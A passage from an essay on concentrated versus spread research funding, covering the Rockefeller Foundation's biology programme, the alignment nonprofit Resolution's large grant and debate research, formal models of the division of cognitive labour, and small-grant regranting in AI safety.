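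Kohler makes a more careful case for the foundation. He finds nothing new in Weaver's idea that physics and chemistry would transform biology. The geneticist T. H. Morgan and his school were already saying that the next major advance would be a chemical understanding of the gene. Kohler thinks Weaver's contribution was to manage research across disciplines, choosing projects to fit a plan and often funding outsiders. As a result, he argues, a new generation of biochemists, many of them from the foundation's programme, emerged in the late 1930s who knew how to use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge.

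The historian Pnina Abir-Am challenged the foundation's reputation in *The Discourse of Physical Power and Biological Knowledge in the 1930s* (1982) and described its policy as the "colonisation" of biology by physics. According to García Deister's *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (2011), Abir-Am's view is that the foundation sped up the turn towards molecular explanations but did not directly bring about the discipline that emerged in the 1960s. García Deister adds that steady funding between 1930 and 1960 does not establish that the foundation was important to the discipline's emergence. She extends the criticism by looking at the operon model, which François Jacob and Jacques Monod developed in Paris to explain how bacteria switch genes on and off.

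*Social Studies of Science* published four replies to Abir-Am in 1984. John Fuerst linked the assessment of the policy to how molecular biology is defined, and Ditta Bartels asked whether the policy had succeeded or failed. Robert Olby discussed Weaver's support for Astbury and Pauling. Edward Yoxen doubted that transferring techniques from physics had been central to the programme. Abir-Am answered all four in the same volume.

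Whether the foundation's money created molecular biology as a discipline is disputed, and the answer depends heavily on how the field is defined. If the term means studying large biological molecules with physical instruments, the foundation funded it from the beginning. If it means the later science of how cells copy, read and control genes, the connection is looser, and much of the foundation's contribution was to methods that others put to new uses. Both sides can accept that the money was useful, and a funder can justify its grants without having created a discipline.

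### What the money changed

Weaver called every research grant "an experiment without a control", because nobody can know what would have happened without it. But other funders would probably not have replaced all of his money in the 1930s. García Deister cites the historian Susan Wright's finding that private foundations were the main source of funding for biological research in the United States and allied countries until 1945. The ideas were already circulating, so the grants most plausibly brought physical methods into biology sooner.

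In 1936 Weaver admitted that a considerable part of the support had increased the amount of research without significantly changing its nature or quality. He thought the programme had succeeded mainly in a smaller number of projects that would not have happened without it, and that even this success was still mostly potential.

Some of the research the foundation supported led nowhere, including work on "mitogenetic radiation", a kind of ultraviolet light that dividing cells were supposed to give off. Researchers found no firm evidence for it and had abandoned the idea by the end of the 1930s. Hormone research did produce real discoveries, but exaggerated claims of cures had provoked a backlash by the mid-1930s, and Weaver was relieved to hand the subject over. His early appeals to the trustees had also suggested that the programme might help to breed "superior men" and make human behaviour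 rational, but its reputation now rests on different results.

### Whether biology had a threshold

Even if the programme greatly accelerated molecular biology, its success does not show that the field had a funding threshold. The programme could have been just as successful if returns were concave and every extra dollar helped without any being decisive. Distinguishing these possibilities would require comparing similar fields that received different amounts of funding.

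Weaver offers one such comparison, between meteorology and applied mathematics. Between 1932 and 1940 the foundation made a few modest grants in meteorology, a field he considered weak in the United States. He wanted a regular programme, but the trustees refused, and he later judged the grants a much less successful venture. He thought larger and longer support might have done for meteorology something like what the foundation had done for applied mathematics, where it supported groups at Brown University and New York University for several years. This is what we would expect if meteorology's funding had stayed below a threshold. But Weaver was judging his own rejected proposal, and the two fields differed in many ways besides funding.

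According to Kohler, Weaver looked for fields within biology that could show results without a large initial investment, but were not so well funded that extra money would bring diminishing returns. These fields would be on the steep middle part of an S-shaped curve. Biochemistry, genetics and cell physiology qualified because they already had good laboratories, trained recruits and clear problems. Nutrition research already had plenty of support from government and the drug industry, so in that field he limited himself to the biochemistry of vitamins.

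Biophysics, at the other extreme, had no university departments and few secure jobs, so able young physicists hesitated to enter it. Building the field would have required new professorships, laboratories and training, which the foundation was unwilling to take on in 1938. Weaver instead recommended the field to a newer foundation that had faith and patience. He therefore passed up the clearest opportunity to test whether a large investment could carry an undeveloped field past its threshold.

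The fields he did support could make good use of modest grants because others had already paid many of their fixed costs. Universities provided the buildings and salaries, often with help from the Rockefeller gifts of the 1920s. This resembles the version of the $30 million example in which each agenda already has $5 million, and thirty small grants achieve more than three large ones. A field without existing laboratories might have achieved very little on grants of $6,700 a year.

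## The argument for one large alignment organisation

The founders of the nonprofit Resolution want to make the kind of investment in the theory of AI alignment that Warren Weaver declined to make in biophysics. Alignment, or getting AI systems to act as people intend, becomes harder when a system is more capable than its supervisors, who may then be unable to tell whether its actions are safe, as Singh explains in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*

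### How Resolution began

Researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and Timaeus launched Resolution in June 2026, originally under the name Sequent. The AISI team had run the Alignment Project and its many small grants. Timaeus is a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn, to alignment. Geoffrey Irving, previously UK AISI's chief scientist, heads Resolution's research. Co-founder Daniel Murfet had earlier given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. The founders changed the name two weeks after the launch because a startup called Sequent had opened about a month before them, as Irving explains in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*.

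The founders hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million at first. In July, Coefficient Giving granted them $160 million, which its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes as its largest AI safety grant ever. Pirate Wires (2026) puts the grant at around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it started as a nonprofit. According to Resolution, $108 million is a base grant and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. The grant was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation, and Coefficient Giving is the sole funder for now.

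### The founders' reasons

Resolution's founders believe that AI far more capable than people could arrive within a few years. They do not expect experiments at AI companies to provide enough evidence, before anyone trains such a system, to be confident that it will behave well. Several small nonprofits work on alignment theory, but Resolution argues that none has yet changed how companies train their most advanced models. The founders think that changing this in two or three years will take more engineering than a small nonprofit can manage.

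Much of that engineering would go into automating research. AI models would propose mathematical arguments and run experiments, and researchers would check the results against both theory and data. Tools for this work are a fixed cost that several research areas can share. The founders also expect a large organisation to raise money and pay for security and computing power more easily.

The founders' main scientific reason for one large organisation is that different areas of alignment research can help each other. For example, singular learning theory might show when to intervene during training, but not what behaviour to aim for. Work on supervising advanced AI might show that. The founders want researchers in these areas to talk constantly, because groups that exchange ideas every six months would do so only six times in three years.

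That calculation holds only if the groups have something new to tell each other. If a useful result takes six months, weekly meetings will not yield 150 rounds of progress in three years. The meetings could still help researchers choose better problems and drop bad ideas sooner. Hiring also takes time. The founders aim to have 40 to 80 full-time staff by mid-2028, so if advanced AI arrived in mid-2029, the organisation would have had about a year at full size.

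### How partial successes could produce convex returns

The earlier calculations added up the value of each agenda separately. If partial successes can combine, the value of one agenda depends on which others the funder supports. This can make returns convex even when no single agenda has a threshold.

Suppose that each research area costs the same and has a 10% chance of solving alignment outright, a 30% chance of a partial success and a 60% chance of achieving nothing. Suppose also that the outcomes are independent and that any two partial successes add up to a full solution. These numbers are invented, but they show the effect:

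| Areas funded | Chance of a solution if areas cannot combine | Chance if partial successes combine | Added by the latest area, if they combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10 points |
| 2 | 19% | 28% | 18 points |
| 3 | 27% | 46% | 18 points |
| 4 | 34% | 61% | 15 points |
| 5 | 41% | 73% | 12 points |

Each extra area adds less than the one before unless the areas are combined. When they are, the second area adds nearly twice as much as the first, and returns to the whole portfolio are S-shaped. A funder that could afford only one area would get little of the benefit of combining them.

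The example supports funding several areas, but not necessarily within one organisation. If separate groups noticed and used half of the possible combinations, two areas would have a 23.5% chance of success. Putting them in one organisation would then add 4.5 percentage points, half the full benefit of combining them. The founders' case therefore depends on how many connections separate groups miss. Their motivating example is work that the UK AISI team and Timaeus did together as separate organisations, so separate groups do make some connections. The founders argue that researchers would find them faster with more time together.

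### Debate and the equilibria that training can reach

One of the founders' examples concerns debate, a method for supervising AI on questions that people cannot answer themselves. Two AI models argue for opposite answers and a human judges the argument. Usually one model, the Proposer, gives and defends an answer, and the other, the Responder, tries to refute it.

In the basic theory of debate, a Proposer that argues perfectly can always win with the right answer and can never beat a perfect Responder with a wrong one. The two models are therefore in equilibrium when the Proposer gives right answers and defends them well, because neither can do better by changing its strategy. But models learn their strategies through training, which may never reach this equilibrium. The founders say debate would then be useless, however safe the equilibrium is. They hope learning theory can show which equilibria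 training will reach, so that researchers know which versions of debate to develop.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows what such a result might look like. Earlier work mostly assumed that the debaters know how the judge decides. Lechner and colleagues assume that they know only a range of possible judges and have to learn from the verdicts, and count the wrong answers the Proposer gives while learning. In some cases, debaters who try to defeat each other cannot learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate can learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

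They also find that a few wrong verdicts can cause many mistakes. For any constant *d* above 1, they construct problems that the best learner can master with *d* mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge is wrong in *k* rounds, every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to *d* × *k*. In the standard theory of learning from a stream of examples, the rate of mistakes eventually falls to about the rate of errors in the feedback, but in debate it may never fall that far.

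These findings give designers of debate methods a reason to consider cooperative versions and to worry more about unreliable judges. They are theorems about a simplified setting with yes-or-no answers, so they do not show how neural networks would behave. Their authors are at the Vector Institute, two Canadian universities and a small research group, and none lists Resolution as an affiliation. The founders want this kind of exchange between areas, and in this case it did not need a large alignment organisation.

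Experiments with people revealed another obstacle to debate. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Beth Barnes, whom he had hired at OpenAI, asked human debaters to argue about physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with a complicated false argument whose flaw neither side could locate. Barnes's team had fixed several earlier problems but could not fix this one, and Irving says there is still no good solution. Learning theory might help by showing whether models would learn to find such flaws as readily as they learn to hide them. Tests on current models cannot show this, because the models' accuracy drops sharply after a few rounds of argument.

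### One organisation with several agendas

Resolution's list of promising areas includes debate, learning theory, game theory, the study of "personas" in model behaviour, and methods for estimating the probability of rare behaviour. The founders plan to start with some of these and choose the final areas based on whom they can hire. In September 2026 the organisation also advertised for a philosopher, according to a listing on Effective Altruism. Although the grant is spread across several agendas, splitting the full $160 million evenly among five areas would give each $32 million, about the whole budget of the funder in the earlier examples.

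A handful of research directors will report to Irving, each with substantial freedom over research, hiring and team culture. The founders chose this federated structure to keep the focus and easy coordination of small teams. It should also limit the time staff spend keeping up with new colleagues, which is the drawback of growth that habryka describes.

The federated structure also makes it harder to get the benefit of size. Suppose Resolution has 80 researchers in five divisions of 16. Kenna and Berche found that the gains from interaction in the field of statistics stop at close to that group size. The whole organisation has 3,160 possible pairs of colleagues, but only 600 are within a division, the same number as in five independent groups of 16. The extra value of a single organisation has to come from the other 2,560 pairs, who are the colleagues most free to ignore each other in a federated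 structure. Sharing a building in Berkeley may help, though some researchers will work from London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

The base grant also includes a small budget for regranting. Resolution plans to pass this money on to good alignment research elsewhere and to infrastructure that the field shares.

### Objections and replies

Resolution's founders concede that experienced researchers who could start new organisations are already scarce, and that they may worsen the shortage by recruiting them. Resolution pays well above nonprofit and academic norms, so smaller groups may struggle to compete. The founders say they will publish openly and quickly by default, try to share their automation tools, and urge funders to support smaller organisations. These measures would partly compensate other groups, but they would not replace a team's only senior theorist if Resolution hired that person.

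How much the field loses depends on where the recruits come from. A mathematician new to alignment adds to the field's total output, whereas a researcher from another alignment nonprofit adds only the difference between what they achieve in the two places. Reed, who interviewed Irving for 80,000 Hours, reports that Irving thinks alignment researchers inside AI companies face diminishing marginal returns and should move to government or independent nonprofits. If he is right, the field loses relatively little when the organisation hires from AI companies.

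Early-career researchers gain less from the plan. At launch, the founders did not intend to hire people who still needed substantial mentoring, and they worried that this could reduce the supply of new ideas. They asked for suggestions and said they were talking to organisations that focus on training. They may since have begun to change course. MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)*, a page where a co-founder offers mentoring, lists "launching or revamping our grantmaking or Fellows program" among possible projects.

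The founders also accept that the pull towards urgent work could make their organisation's research too uniform. They stayed out of the AI companies partly because they believe the same pull has narrowed safety research there to too few approaches. They plan to counter this by making the portfolio part of the culture from the start and by supporting independent groups. The directors' autonomy should help, but all of them depend on one chief scientist and, for now, one funder. A single rejection from Resolution also shuts a researcher out of all its agendas, which would not happen if separate small groups ran them.

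Researchers also disagree about whether alignment needs this theory at all. Irving recalls that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, argued when both were at OpenAI that a model trained on good behaviour would generalise to good behaviour as it grew more capable. If that is true, the theoretical agendas are worth less at every level of funding, whether or not their returns are convex. Irving distrusts such generalisation and cites Sparrow, a DeepMind model that mostly avoided racist statements when answering factual questions but readily wrote racist poems once it was also trained to write poetry. Amodei's supporters could reply that Sparrow was much weaker than today's models.

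### Results so far and evidence of a threshold

Resolution's achievements in its first months were organisational. By early August it had merged with Timaeus, secured an office and hired nearly 30 people, according to Astral Codex Ten. It was already looking for someone to help secure the next tenfold increase in funding. None of this shows that research becomes more productive as the organisation grows, particularly since many early staff were already doing alignment research elsewhere.

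The failure of small theory groups to influence the training of advanced models is weak evidence of a size threshold. The groups may all have been too small, but it is also possible that the theory is very hard, that companies have little interest in it, or that the groups have not had enough time. No large theory organisation existed for comparison. The founders say they need a "critical mass" of researchers, but they do not explain why it should be 40 people rather than 20.

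Timaeus's history suggests that any threshold for useful early work is much lower. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) reports that Timaeus began in 2023 as a planned six-month project with $143,000, then received another $455,000 that autumn and $3.5 million in two grants in 2025. With this money and some further support in 2024, it developed what its founders describe as one of the few alignment agendas to connect pure theory to practical applications in models with billions of parameters. A few million dollars was therefore enough to produce work that the founders now cite as a reason to invest far more. Changing how AI companies train their models may still require a much larger sum.

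The argument about slow exchange of ideas supports frequent contact, which separate groups could also get by sharing an office. The claim about partial successes would be better evidence of convex returns if true, and Resolution's growth offers a chance to check it. If useful results per researcher rise as the staff grows from 30 to 80, and the additional results draw on more than one area, that would suggest increasing returns. Better AI tools could produce the same rise, so the comparison should include smaller groups with access to similar models. Outsiders will learn much less from the release of the conditional $52 million, since it depends on hiring and computing needs rather than research results.

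## The case for spreading across rival research programmes

A funder that doubts anyone can pick the right agenda in advance may prefer several separate attempts to one large organisation. Philosophers of science have studied a general version of this choice, the division of cognitive labour, which concerns how a community should divide its researchers among rival approaches to one problem. In the $30 million example, the total value was the sum of the values of every agenda's results. But rивals aim at the same result, so once one succeeds, a second success adds little.

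### Why a community should not all back the favourite

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher 1990) begins with the chemists who gave up the phlogiston theory of burning for Lavoisier's new chemistry in the late eighteenth century. Kitcher imagines that one experiment tips the evidence from 51–49 in favour of the old theory to 51–49 against it. If every chemist followed the evidence, the whole profession would change sides within days. Kitcher thinks a community that behaved like this would be badly run, because it would stop work on a theory that still had nearly an even chance of being true. In a real case, a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the idea of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physical arguments seemed to rule it out.

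In Kitcher's model, chemists want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to work. Each method has a success function, which gives the chance of finding the structure when *n* people use that method. The chance starts at zero and rises towards a ceiling *p*, the method's chance of success with unlimited staff. To keep the algebra short, Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two functions.

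He first considers a concave success function, *p*(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ), where *k* measures how quickly a method responds to extra people. With *N* researchers in total, the best number to put on the more promising method is

*N*/2 + (ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂)/(2*k*)

The community should therefore start from an even split and move some people to the more promising method. It should abandon the weaker method only if the other is much more promising, the community is small, or adding people improves the methods' chances slowly. Suppose there are 100 chemists, *k* is 0.05, and the ceilings are 50% for crystallography and 30% for model-building. The best division is then 55 to 45, which gives a 73.6% chance of success, compared with 49.7% if all 100 use crystallography.

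Chemists would not reach this division if each chose the method more likely to work. Kitcher also considers chemists who know how many people use each method and join whichever group would then be more likely to succeed. They cluster too, because a large group on a promising method is likely to succeed with or without them. The community needs each chemist to go where the marginal return is highest, meaning where one more person would add the most.

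A funder that controls the whole budget can choose the best division directly. The problem returns when many funders each back the agenda they consider most likely to succeed.

### What happens when success needs a critical mass

Kitcher also works through an S-shaped success function. Its threshold is at half the number of researchers needed to reach the ceiling, and its efficient scale is at three-quarters. With the same 100 chemists and the same ceilings of 50% and 30%, the best division depends on how many people each method needs:

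| Researchers needed to reach a method's ceiling | Best division | Chance of success | Chance if all use the better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | At least 30 on each | 80% | 50% |
| 60 | 53 and 47 | 74.5% | 50% |
| 100 | All on the better method | 50% | 50% |
| 150 | All on the better method | 37% | 37% |

When each method needs 60 people, the community does best by dividing its people so that neither method reaches its ceiling. The last few people needed to bring crystallography to its ceiling would add almost nothing there but a lot to model-building. Once a method needs the whole community, the community does better by putting everyone on one method. This agrees with Bobtcheff and colleagues, who derived a cutoff of twice the threshold for curves of this shape.

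The economists Dasgupta and Maskin argue in *The simple economics of research portfolios* that society should generally run several projects on a problem at once, because the outcome of each is uncertain. They make an exception where increasing returns outweigh the benefits of diversification, and argue that society should then pursue only one project.

Kitcher extends his argument from methods to theories. Suppose two theories compete and the evidence gives them probabilities of *q*₁ and *q*₂. Putting everyone on the likelier theory gains *u*₁ if it is true and loses the same amount if it is false. Dividing the researchers gains a smaller amount, *u*₂, if the true theory overcomes its problems and the false one does not. With enough people on each, dividing is better when

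*p* × *u*₂ > (*q*₁ − *q*₂) × *u*₁

where *p* is the chance that a true theory overcomes its problems. If the evidence is split 55–45 and *u*₂ is half of *u*₁, dividing is better as long as *p* is above 20%. If the evidence is split 80–20, no value of *p* is high enough. The case for supporting a rival theory is thus strongest when the evidence is close.

### How prizes change the division

Selfish researchers can divide their labour better than high-minded ones. Kitcher imagines chemists who care only about winning a prize, and assumes that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. Crowding makes a method less attractive, because more people share its chance of winning. In the concave example with 100 chemists, 66 settle on crystallography and 34 on model-building. The group's chance of success is 72.7%, less than a percentage point below the best possible.

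Prizes work less reliably when returns are S-shaped. If each method needs 30 people and everyone starts on crystallography, each chemist has a 0.5% chance of the prize. A chemist who switched to model-building alone would have a chance of about 0.1%, so nobody moves, even though dividing the chemists between the two methods would raise the community's chance of success from 50% to 80%. Kitcher's remedy is for several people to move together, as when a laboratory director redirects a whole group. In this example, seven chemists who switched together would each have a chance of about 0.6%. Others would then gain by joining them, until 37 people were building models.

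For the same reason, an agenda below its threshold might attract nobody even when it deserves support. A single grant that pays for a whole team can get the agenda past that threshold when seven separate decisions could not. Kitcher's model therefore supports spreading a community's effort across methods, but in groups large enough to be productive.

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) examines the rule that the first person to make a discovery gets the credit and everyone else gets little or nothing, however close they were. Strevens argues that this rule allocates researchers especially well when later successes bring society little extra benefit.

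Rubin and Schneider's *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* describes Strevens's model, in which two research programmes have chances of success *s*₁ and *s*₂, each of which rises with diminishing returns as people are added. Unlike Kitcher, Strevens allows both programmes to succeed. The community wants to maximise the chance of at least one success, *s*₁ + *s*₂ − *s*₁*s*₂. A programme earns the credit if it is the only one to succeed, or if both succeed and it is first.

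Rubin and Schneider use an example with 100 researchers, in which *n* people give the stronger programme a success chance of *n*/(*n* + 10) and the weaker one a chance of *n*/(*n* + 50). If only one success counts, the best division is 70 people on the stronger programme and 30 on the weaker. If society valued every success separately, the best division would put about 39 people on the stronger programme, because that programme needs few people to do well. More people should join it when only one success counts, because the weaker programme's success is then often redundant.

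The priority rule, which rewards only the first success, also pushes researchers toward the stronger programme. Suppose the members of a programme share its reward equally, and each programme is equally likely to be first when both succeed. If society rewarded every success in full, 70 people would join the stronger programme. Under the priority rule, 90 would. That is too many in this example, but it lowers the chance of at least one success only slightly, from 92.2% at the best division to 91.7%. Putting all 100 people on the stronger programme gives 90.9%, so the division matters much less here than in Kitcher's examples.

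Because Strevens assumes diminishing returns, his model cannot show whether the priority rule would get researchers over a threshold. Others doubt that the rule works as he describes even when returns diminish. Rubin and Schneider point out that credit depends on who hears about a discovery. In their simulation, two scientists make the same discovery, and each colleague credits whichever of them is closer in a network of contacts. Well-connected scientists get the credit more often, and researchers who expect this choose their programmes accordingly. A community that starts at the ideal 70–30 division soon moves away from it. In *Novelty versus Replicability*, Romero (2017) objects that the defence of the priority rule assumes findings will replicate, while the rule discourages people from checking them.

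Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, adds that institutions inside and outside science affect this division, as well as individuals responding to incentives. For example, a funder that wants a neglected agenda to grow can pay for it without waiting for the hope of a prize to attract people.

### Exploring a landscape of approaches

Kitcher and Strevens assume that researchers know each programme's chance of success. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulate researchers who must find out which approaches are promising. They represent a research topic as a grid of 10,201 squares. Each square is one approach, which combines a question, instruments, a method of analysis and background theory. The square's height is the importance of the truths the approach would reveal. Most of the grid is flat, but it has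 two hills.

The simulated scientists start at random points on the flat part and follow simple rules. Those in the control group ignore everyone else, keep walking while the ground rises, and try a new direction when it falls. A group of ten found both peaks in 95 of 100 runs, but half of the successful runs took more than 2,553 rounds. Doubling the number of scientists to 20 halved the typical time. Once there were 30 or more, adding another 10 made little difference.

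"Followers", who prefer approaches that others have already tried, did badly and often circled on each other's trails without reaching a hill. Ten followers never found both peaks, and even 200 found both in only 12% of runs. A community of 400 followers explored 17% of the valuable squares before it stopped making progress. The same number of controls explored 24% in 500 rounds and 69% in 10,000.

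"Mavericks" avoid approaches that others have tried. Communities made up only of mavericks vastly outperformed other communities, and adding mavericks to a community of followers made the followers more productive. Weisberg and Muldoon conclude that a mixture of mavericks and followers is ideal in many areas of research.

These results are fragile. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson argue in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy, and that Weisberg and Muldoon reached their conclusions about dividing labour because of errors. They also extend the model and find reason to doubt that learning from others helps on complex landscapes. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reproduced the original results in a different programming language, but found that small changes to the rules the simulated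 scientists follow affect the results.

Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, starts from the finding that a community made up only of mavericks does better than one made up only of any other type of researcher. This suggests that everyone should look for novel approaches, a conclusion she attributes to implausible modelling choices. In her own landscape model, a community benefits, under certain conditions, when some people explore new areas and others follow to study those areas more fully. The dispute is therefore mostly about which mixture of researchers is best and when.

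None of this tests the case for concentrating funding. In Weisberg and Muldoon's model, research costs nothing, and one scientist learns everything about a square in a single visit. No approach needs a minimum number of scientists, so splitting up can never leave a group too small to succeed. Weisberg and Muldoon warn against drawing quantitative conclusions before someone relaxes these assumptions.

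Shahar Avin added funding to this kind of model through a central body that decides which scientists can work. On large landscapes, a funder that chose some projects at random did better than one that relied on peer review. A funder that always picks the proposals that look best on current knowledge tends to keep returning to familiar areas.

### When researchers should talk less

Resolution's founders want researchers in different areas to talk constantly. Kevin Zollman, whose work is reviewed in Muldoon's *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor* (2013), found a possible drawback. In his simulations, researchers repeatedly try whichever of two methods they think is better, and also see the results of the people they are in contact with. If everyone is in contact, a run of unlucky results can lead them all to drop the better method, and nobody then collects the evidence that would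 correct the mistake. In a sparser network, some people miss the discouraging results and keep using the better method. These communities settle on it more often, though they take longer.

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later varied Zollman's settings and found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard to learn about, as when there are few researchers, little data and almost no difference between the methods. This is weak support for keeping groups apart. Where limiting communication does help, a funder with a deadline would also have to weigh the greater reliability against the delay.

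### The $30 million example when one success is enough

If we read the returns curve in the $30 million example as a success function, we can work out how many rivals a funder should support. An agenda that receives *x* million dollars would succeed with probability *f*(*x*) = *x*²/(100 + *x*²).

Suppose one success is enough and the agendas succeed or fail independently. If the funder splits its money equally among *k* agendas, the chance of at least one success is 1 − [1 − *f*(30/*k*)]ᵏ. That chance is 90.0% for one agenda, 90.5% for two and 87.5% for three. Funding two agendas is therefore best, compared with three when every success counted.

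The change comes from duplicate successes. Three grants of $10 million, each with a 50% chance of success, produce 1.5 successes on average, but 0.625 of those are duplicates. Two grants of $15 million average only 1.38 successes, but fewer of those are duplicates.

We can also derive the result from the efficient scale. The chance that every agenda fails is the product of their chances of failure, so the logarithms of those chances add. Minimising the chance of total failure therefore means maximising the sum of ln(1 + *x*²/100) across agendas. This curve is also S-shaped, but its threshold is $10 million rather than $5.8 million, and its efficient scale is $19.8 million rather than $10 million. A budget of $30 million covers about one and a half agendas at that scale, so the choice is between one and two.

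So far, enough money would make any agenda almost certain to succeed. In practice an agenda may be a dead end because its central idea is wrong. If each agenda independently has a 50% chance of being a dead end, even an unlimited budget gives a single agenda only a 50% chance of success. Two could together reach 75% and three 87.5%, so it is worth paying for more attempts:

| Agendas funded | Grant to each ($ million) | No dead ends | Independent dead ends | One shared dead end |
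|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 2 | 15 | 90.5% | 57.2% | 45.3% |
| 3 | 10 | 87.5% | 57.8% | 43.8% |
| 4 | 7.5 | 83.2% | 54.8% | 41.6% |
| 6 | 5 | 73.8% | 46.9% | 36.9% |
| 30 | 1 | 25.8% | 13.8% | 12.9% |

If dead ends are independent, three agendas are slightly better than two, and three remains better as long as the chance of a dead end is above about 42%. Making dead ends even more likely does not raise the best number to four. When success is very unlikely, multiple successes are rare, so the chance of at least one success is almost the same as the average number of successes. The calculation is then nearly the same as the original one, in which three was best. Doubt about which agenda will work is therefore a good reason to fund three agendas on this curve rather than one, but not to fund thirty.

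### When rivals fail together

In the last column of the table, all the agendas depend on the same assumption, which has a 50% chance of being false. Adding a second agenda raises the chance of success by only 0.3 percentage points, compared with 12.2 points when the dead ends are independent. The best number of agendas falls back to two because every grant is wasted if the assumption is false, and otherwise the funder faces the same problem as in the column without dead ends.

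A funder should therefore look for agendas that would fail for different reasons, even if some of them are less promising. Suppose it has given $15 million to one agenda and has another $15 million to spend. Spending it on a similar agenda that rests on the same assumption would raise the total chance of success to 45.3%. Spending it on an unrelated agenda would raise the total to 45.9%, even if that agenda were only half as likely to be sound (25% rather than 50%).

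Dasgupta and Maskin also argue that when scientists of similar ability pursue projects with highly correlated risks, we should expect them to make the same discovery more than once. If several of a funder's grantees reach the same result, the funder may have paid for the same attempt several times, though it may take the result as a sign that it chooses well.

The independence of research programmes is hard to verify in advance. Programmes with different names may use the same data or rely on the same assumption about how a system works, even when separate organisations run them.

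### Where the curves come from

The models identify conditions under which a community does worse when everyone backs the favourite. They do not show how often real research meets those conditions, because the modellers chose the success functions themselves. Kitcher adapted his S-shaped curve from an equation for population growth. *Rational allocation of resources to scientific research* instead gives every field logarithmic returns, which it calls "an idealized but not wholly unrealistic assumption". In a model with logarithmic returns, spreading money across equally promising fields will come out best whether or not real research has thresholds.

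Kitcher also assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. If nobody can tell whether a proposed solution works, a second agenda that reaches the same answer by another route is useful as a check, and calculations that count only a single success would undervalue it. They would also undervalue a second agenda if partial successes can combine, as Resolution's founders hope.

Kitcher answers the worry that the probabilities are unknown by arguing that researchers already make rough judgements of this kind, for example that a method has too many people working on it or too few to get anywhere. Those judgements may be enough to reject an extreme division, but they are much less useful for locating a threshold, and its location can reverse whether concentrating or spreading is better. If each grant has an independent 50% chance of funding a dead end and the efficient scale is $10 million,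 three large grants have a 57.8% chance of producing a success and thirty grants of $1 million have a 13.8% chance. If the efficient scale is $1 million, the three large grants have an 87.1% chance, while the thirty small ones are almost certain to produce a success.

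## Small grants and regranting in AI safety

Some AI safety funders have spread their money for years, mostly through grants much smaller than the $1 million grants in the earlier examples. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, totaling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, which ran it. The average grant was about $43,000, so Resolution's $160 million grant would have paid for about 3,700 grants of that size.

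### The case for many judges

Much of the practitioners' case is about who chooses the projects. In regranting, a funder gives several people their own budgets to make grants. Manifund, a nonprofit grants platform, has run a regranting programme since 2023 and credits the FTX Future Fund, a short-lived philanthropic fund, with pioneering the idea. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* argues that any one grantmaker's contacts and expertise cover only part of a field, and that the first $100,000 many people grant will therefore be better spent than the last $100,000 a professional grants. The argument is that returns diminish as each grantmaker gives out more money, which could be true whatever the shape of the returns curve for each research agenda.

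Adding judges who can each approve grants alone gets more good projects funded, but also more bad ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 projects apply and 20 are good. Each judge recognises a good project 30% of the time and mistakes a bad one for good 5% of the time. A single judge would fund 6 good projects and 4 bad ones. Six independent judges would fund about 18 good projects and 21 bad ones. The funder gets nearly three times as many good projects, but more than half of its grants now go to bad ones. If all grants are the same size and bad projects merely waste money, the extra judges are worthwhile as long as a good project is worth at least two and a half times what it costs.

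Small grants also give newcomers a start. EA Funds points out that most people who want to found an organisation must weigh a safe job against months of uncertain fundraising. It says a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot goes ahead. It also hopes to find projects it would never have thought to ask for, because anyone can apply at any time. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by a former manager, credits year-round applications with bringing in opportunities that other funders did not see. Manifund adds that regrantors can offer advice and introductions, which a programme officer with hundreds of grants rarely has time for.

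Finally, each failed grant wastes little money. EA Funds expects most early-stage grants to achieve little or nothing, and the occasional big success to make up for the rest. About 230 grants of the Long-Term Future Fund's average size would have to fail completely to waste as much as one failed grant of $10 million. This comparison assumes that failed projects do no harm. A project that spreads dangerous information, for instance, could do harm that far outweighs the loss of its grant, and when any judge can approve a grant alone, one mistaken judge is enough to fund such a project.

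### The Long-Term Future Fund and its successor

The Long-Term Future Fund relied on part-time managers whose main work was on the kinds of projects they funded. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that it paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants from January 2022 to April 2023. It accepted 37% of applications and took a median of 29 days to respond.

The fund closed in 2026. *Closing the LTFF*, the outgoing team's announcement, notes that other funders now run large programmes in the same areas and that the managers consider their other work more valuable. Some of the grants the managers liked best, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies, also created legal and reputational risks for the fund's parent charity. The managers will direct up to three-quarters of the remaining money, mostly through a new platform run by Lightcone Infrastructure.

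The rest goes to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which is open for applications. EA Funds has given it a full-time team and about $1 million to start. Its grants will typically be below $150,000 and rarely above $300,000. It has not yet promised a response time, but it plans to publish its first quarterly report by the end of 2026.

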